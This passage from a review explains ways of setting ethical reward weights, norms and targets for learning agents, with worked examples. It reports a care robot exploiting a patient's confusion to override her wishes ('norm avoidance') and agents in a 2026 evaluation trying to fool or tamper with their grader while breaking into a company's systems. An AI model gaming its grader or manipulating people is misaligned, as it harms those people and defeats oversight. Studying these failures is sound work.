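An example with invented numbers shows why that state is so demanding. Suppose delivery is worth 10, and each step of delay cuts a reward's value by 10%. A robot that is 10 steps from its goal, and could make a rescue at step 6 by taking a two-step detour, needs a weight of about 1.2 to choose the rescue. If the robot could instead deliver immediately, and the person were 5 steps away and 5 steps back, it would need a weight of about 11. A designer who tested only the first situation would choose a weight too low for the second.

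Dargasz trained a robot with a weight of 3.45, slightly below the calculated minimum for all states. In 1,000 test runs, it delivered every package, pushed nobody off the bridge and apparently made all 874 rescues that were needed. It learned to wait for people to leave the bridge before crossing, and to stand where it expected someone to fall in. But a robot trained this way in another version of the world, when placed next to its delivery point, walked around that point. Delivery ended the training run, so the robot had learned not to deliver before a rescue. These habits suited one simulated world, and a designer has to recalculate the weight and retrain the robot for each new one.

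The required weight of 3.56 reflects the value the designer gave the alternative, not how much anyone values a life. If the designer made delivery worth twice as much, the required weight would double, even though nobody's values had changed. Any weight above the required one would produce the same behavior, so the method effectively turns a weight into a fixed priority.

People may not want a machine to put ethics first in every case. In one of Dargasz's simulations, someone is stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The robot could deliver its package on the way to the rescue by taking a slightly longer route, but it goes straight to the person because it puts ethics first. Dargasz suggests that the detour would probably be morally permissible. Researchers could survey people about cases like this, and about which acts a machine must always avoid and which are merely admirable.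 Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues need both kinds of judgement for the ethical reward, but they leave the choice of moral theory to others.

With several values, the designer also needs to know how to rank them. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a simulated vehicle with the values of safety, comfort and achievement (the vehicle's own task). The vehicle behaves differently when the order changes. Data such as the rankings researchers estimated for Dutch residents' energy values could supply such an order. The method of Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) instead starts with a range of possible weights and narrows it by interacting with people, so that one learning system can adapt to different preferences.

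### Searching for the best norms

A designer can also change the rules of a society and leave its members alone. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, search for the set of norms that best promotes a value, using a simulated society that collects and redistributes taxes. Their method has four steps:

1. List the variables that describe the society, such as each person's wealth.
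2. Write the norms with adjustable numbers in them, such as tax rates.
3. Choose the values to promote, and write a formula that scores how well a state of the society fulfils each one.
4. Have a computer search for the numbers that give the highest score.

The third step largely determines the outcome. Suppose three people would earn 10, 20 and 90 without taxes. A flat tax takes the same share from each and divides the money equally, but people work less when taxes rise, so a tax rate of *t* reduces everyone's earnings by 0.8*t*. For this invented society, the search gives these results:

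| What the formula scores | Best tax rate | Final incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 0% | 10, 20, 90 |
| Equality × total income | 38% | 15, 19, 50 |
| Income of the poorest person | 46% | 15, 18, 42 |
| Equality | 100% | 8, 8, 8 |

(Equality here runs from 0, when one person has everything, to 1, when all incomes are the same.)

Each of the four rates is correct for the goal the designer set. The last formula counts only equality, so its rate leaves even the poorest person worse off than no tax would. *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2025) reviews a larger project, the AI Economist, in which simulated citizens learn how to respond to taxes while a simulated planner learns how to set them. Economists chose how the planner balances equality against productivity, because its target is a formula from economic theory.

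Montes and Sierra acknowledge that equality can mean redistributing wealth in tax policy and sharing the chores fairly at home, and they let the designer alone decide what a value means in each setting. They also provide two tools for checking the results. One measures how much each norm contributes, using the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average improvement a norm brings across every order in which the norms could be added. Suppose a society scores 0.2 on equality with neither norm, 0.5 with a tax, 0.3 with a payment to the poor and 0.8 with both. The tax adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.4. By the same calculation, the payment's Shapley value is 0.2.

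The other tool tests how norms chosen to promote one value affect another. This would reveal the problem with the 100% tax, but only if the designer had included income among the values. Maha Riad and colleagues (2023) search for norms that promote several values at once in a society whose members differ.

Researchers could use a survey to choose the formula, because people can judge the table's last column without knowing any economics. They could show people pairs of simulated societies and ask which is better. If someone prefers the society with 15, 19 and 50 to the one with 10, 20 and 90, and also to the one with 8, 8 and 8, those answers rule out two of the four formulas.

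### Fitting weights to judged cases

A target can also be a set of verdicts on particular cases. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) start from the common philosophical view that whether an action is right or wrong depends on the balance of reasons for and against it. They use the same cycle of trying weights, scoring them and adjusting them, but without simulating a society.

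In their example, your mother has given you a piece of cake and made you promise to eat it. She is watching on a video call, and your hungry niece, who stole a toy earlier today, is looking at the cake. Your promise and your own pleasure each have a weight of 2 in favor of eating it. Your niece's hunger has a weight of 3 in favor of giving it to her, and her pleasure has a weight of 2, but the theft has a weight of 3 against rewarding her. If we simply compare the totals, eating the cake wins by 4 to 2. The model also lets other facts change a reason's weight. If your mother released you from the promise, its weight would fall to zero and the two options would tie.

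The researchers set these weights by hand for illustration. To learn weights from data, they use a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It starts with many random sets of weights and scores each by how well it reproduces the known right answers to a set of cases. It keeps the best sets, combines them, makes small random changes and repeats. People can then use the final weights to judge new cases, and can read them to see how much each factor counted.

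Different weights can fit the same verdicts, however. Suppose people agree on three cases about the care robot:

- The danger of missing a vital drug outweighs the patient's wish for secrecy.
- The minor harm of missing a vitamin pill does not.
- That minor harm does outweigh it if the patient once asked the robot to keep the doctor informed.

Weights of 5 for serious danger, 3 for secrecy, 1 for minor harm and 4 for the earlier request fit all three verdicts, as do weights of 9, 3, 2 and 2. But if the patient skips an exercise class and no harm results, the earlier request outweighs secrecy under the first set and not under the second. The three verdicts don't determine which set the algorithm should use. Researchers could make a case like this their next survey question, since the verdict would eliminate one of the sets.

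This method aims to match a list of correct verdicts, which somebody has to decide. The Andersons used ethicists' verdicts, and a designer who wants collective preferences could use majority verdicts from a random sample. The kidney studies suggest asking each person more than once, because people waver on close cases. An algorithm that fits every answer perfectly would also fit that wavering.

Machines may also exploit the conditions under which a reason no longer applies. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance. For instance, a care robot that may override a patient's wishes only when she is confused might learn to ask her questions at two in the morning, when she is more likely to be confused. The thesis proposes ways to discourage this. It also proposes an algorithm that extracts the reasons behind people's decisions from data,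 so that designers don't have to list every exception.

### Letting selection set the trade-off

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study which trade-offs survive when agents compete. Each agent must choose between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards one of the two in each generation, the same one for every agent. Only agents that made the rewarded choice leave copies of themselves.

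Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in 20%. An individual agent does best by always choosing the task, but a line of agents that all do this dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The table shows what happens to lines with different habits over five generations, four that reward the task and one that rewards conduct, assuming every successful agent leaves three copies.

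| Share choosing the task | Individual's average chance of reward | Line's size after five generations, as a multiple of its starting size |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0 |
| 95% | 77% | 9.9 |
| 80% | 68% | 19.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 7.6 |

Long-run growth depends on 0.8 × log *q* + 0.2 × log(1 – *q*), where *q* is the share choosing the task. Growth is highest when *q* is 0.8, which matches the 80% in the environment. Selection can therefore produce this trade-off without anyone specifying it.

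The paper compares this with fixed weights, under which a valuable enough task can outweigh any rule. Suppose an agent's chance of breaking a rule is 1 / (1 + *e*^(5 – *V*)), where *V* is the task's value. The chance is 12% if *V* is 3 and more than 99% if *V* is 10, even if people would never approve of breaking the rule. Rodriguez-Soto's smallest sufficient weight has the same problem when the rewards change. If the harmful path in the earlier example earned 30 instead of 10, *w* would have to exceed 23.

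An agent that learns from experience avoids this by counting what people reward in each kind of situation. Suppose it starts as if it had seen each choice rewarded once, and people then reward following the rule 100 times in a row. Its chance of breaking the rule falls to 1 in 102, or about 1%. Later training can undo this. Only 10 rounds in an environment that rewards only the task raise the chance to 11 in 112, or about 10%, and 100 rounds raise it to 50%. An agent that kept only its last 50 experiences would by then have lost everything people taught it. Brennan and colleagues therefore consider building some prohibitions in from the start. Later training can't weaken these, but experience also can't correct them if they are mistaken.

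The target here is whatever the environment rewards. Brennan and colleagues warn that agents learn bad conduct from a bad environment as effectively as they learn good conduct from a good one. Their opening example is an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when about 700 AI agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigation found that many of the agents' actions aimed to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. Brennan and colleagues don't claim to know how the agents acquired this behavior.

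A survey could set the rewards, but where people disagree, the robot would then treat similar cases differently. If 80% of people want the robot to report a certain kind of missed dose to the doctor, and the environment rewards each answer in proportion, the robot will report it 80% of the time and keep quiet the other 20%. This gives the minority its share of decisions, much like following a randomly chosen person, but whether a particular patient's doctor finds out would depend on chance. The 80% reporting rate also depends on the model's assumptions. The best rate can be different if the agents don't all face the same reward or if a wrong choice isn't fatal.

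### Weights from variation

In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) propose getting weights from the simulation itself, so that they can test military AI in far more scenarios than people could judge one by one. They assume that commanders have already approved a measure for each ethical consideration, and derive the weights from how much each measure varies.

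Their example has an autonomous weapon, two scenarios, and two considerations: protecting one's own forces and using proportionate force.

| Consideration | Average in scenario 1 | Average in scenario 2 | Scenario 1's share of variance | Expert's estimate of that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force protection | 15 | 8 | 0.74 | 0.7 |
| Proportionality | 4 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.1 |

The first method calculates the entropy of each consideration's variance shares, which is highest when the shares are equal. This gives force protection a weight of 0.54 and proportionality 0.46, and scenario 1 scores higher, by 9.94 to 8.92. Another method gives a consideration more weight the further the simulation differs from the expert's estimates. The weights become 0.07 for force protection and 0.93 for proportionality, and scenario 2 scores higher, by 9.86 to 4.77.

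Akay and colleagues conclude that human judgement is important, and the reversal supports this. But neither formula measures how much anyone cares about proportionality. If the expert had predicted proportionality's variance shares exactly, the second method would have given it a weight of zero. The entropy method also gives the most weight to a consideration that varies equally in every option, although the researchers say they want to give such a consideration less weight.

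A designer can use variation to see where a consideration can affect the choice. If every option carries the same risk to civilians, that risk won't help choose between them, but that doesn't mean civilians matter less. Surveying people on how much risk to soldiers they would accept to avoid a given risk to civilians would supply an actual ethical weight, and the designer would no longer need the variances. This is especially important because Akay and colleagues suggest that an autonomous weapon could derive its own weights before deciding whether to fire, with or without a human estimate.

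### A target chosen by vote

Democratic AI, which Raphael Koster, Jan Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, used people's votes to set its target. Groups of four people played an investment game online. Each player received some coins, often with one getting more than the rest, and chose how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a redistribution scheme divided it among the players.

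Suppose one player has 10 coins and puts in 5, while three players have 2 coins each and put in both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three common ideas of fairness divide it differently:

| Scheme | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

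The researchers recorded people playing, trained neural networks to imitate them, and used a learning system to search for a scheme that would win the most votes from these simulated players. Its scheme reduced the initial inequality and gave little to players who contributed a small part of what they had. New groups of real people then played under this scheme and rival ones, and a majority voted for the machine's.

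People voted on schemes they had experienced for a few rounds, which is better evidence than an opinion about an unfamiliar rule. But with one rich player and three poorer ones, a scheme can win by three votes to one however badly it treats the rich player. The researchers also chose majority support as the target. If they had chosen a scheme that nobody strongly rejected as the target instead, the system might have found a different one.

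### From simulated people to real ones

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) states the general problem for machines that learn with several objectives. Designers can compute all the efficient trade-offs, where no objective can improve without another getting worse, but the calculation doesn't determine which one to use. *Metanormative Theory for RL Based Moral Agents* addresses a question that has to be settled first, how to turn moral good and evil into something a learning machine can measure.

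Designers could also try to automate the target, by estimating utilities from happiness data or by using language models as respondents. Either way, the information still comes from real people who answered earlier questions, and the simulation adds its own errors to theirs.

Even with the right target, the weights work only if real people behave like the simulated ones. There is little evidence that they do. The commuter and delivery robot examples use small artificial worlds. Montes and Sierra assume perfect enforcement in their tax example, so they don't have to model how people would respond to the rules. Akay and colleagues used 1,200 randomly drawn numbers in place of a battlefield simulation, and Brennan and colleagues tested their theory on small neural networks. Democratic AI is the exception, because real people voted on the result, but they were playing a short game for small sums.

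People's responses to the robot could change which weight is best. Suppose the patients in the simulated care home never change their habits, but real patients start hiding missed doses once they learn how often the robot reports them. A weight of 0.8 might then lead to 14 relapses a year instead of the simulated 9. A weight of 0.6 would be better however relapses are weighed against unwanted reports, because it would lead to only 12 relapses and fewer such reports. In the simulation, 0.8 was the better choice for anyone who thought a relapse more than 30 times as bad as an unwanted report.

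A care company could check for this with a pilot, but one home would be too small. A home with a true average of 9 relapses a year could have anywhere from about 3 to 15 by chance. Ten homes should have about 90 relapses a year in total if the simulation is right, give or take about 19 by chance, and about 140 if patients are hiding doses.
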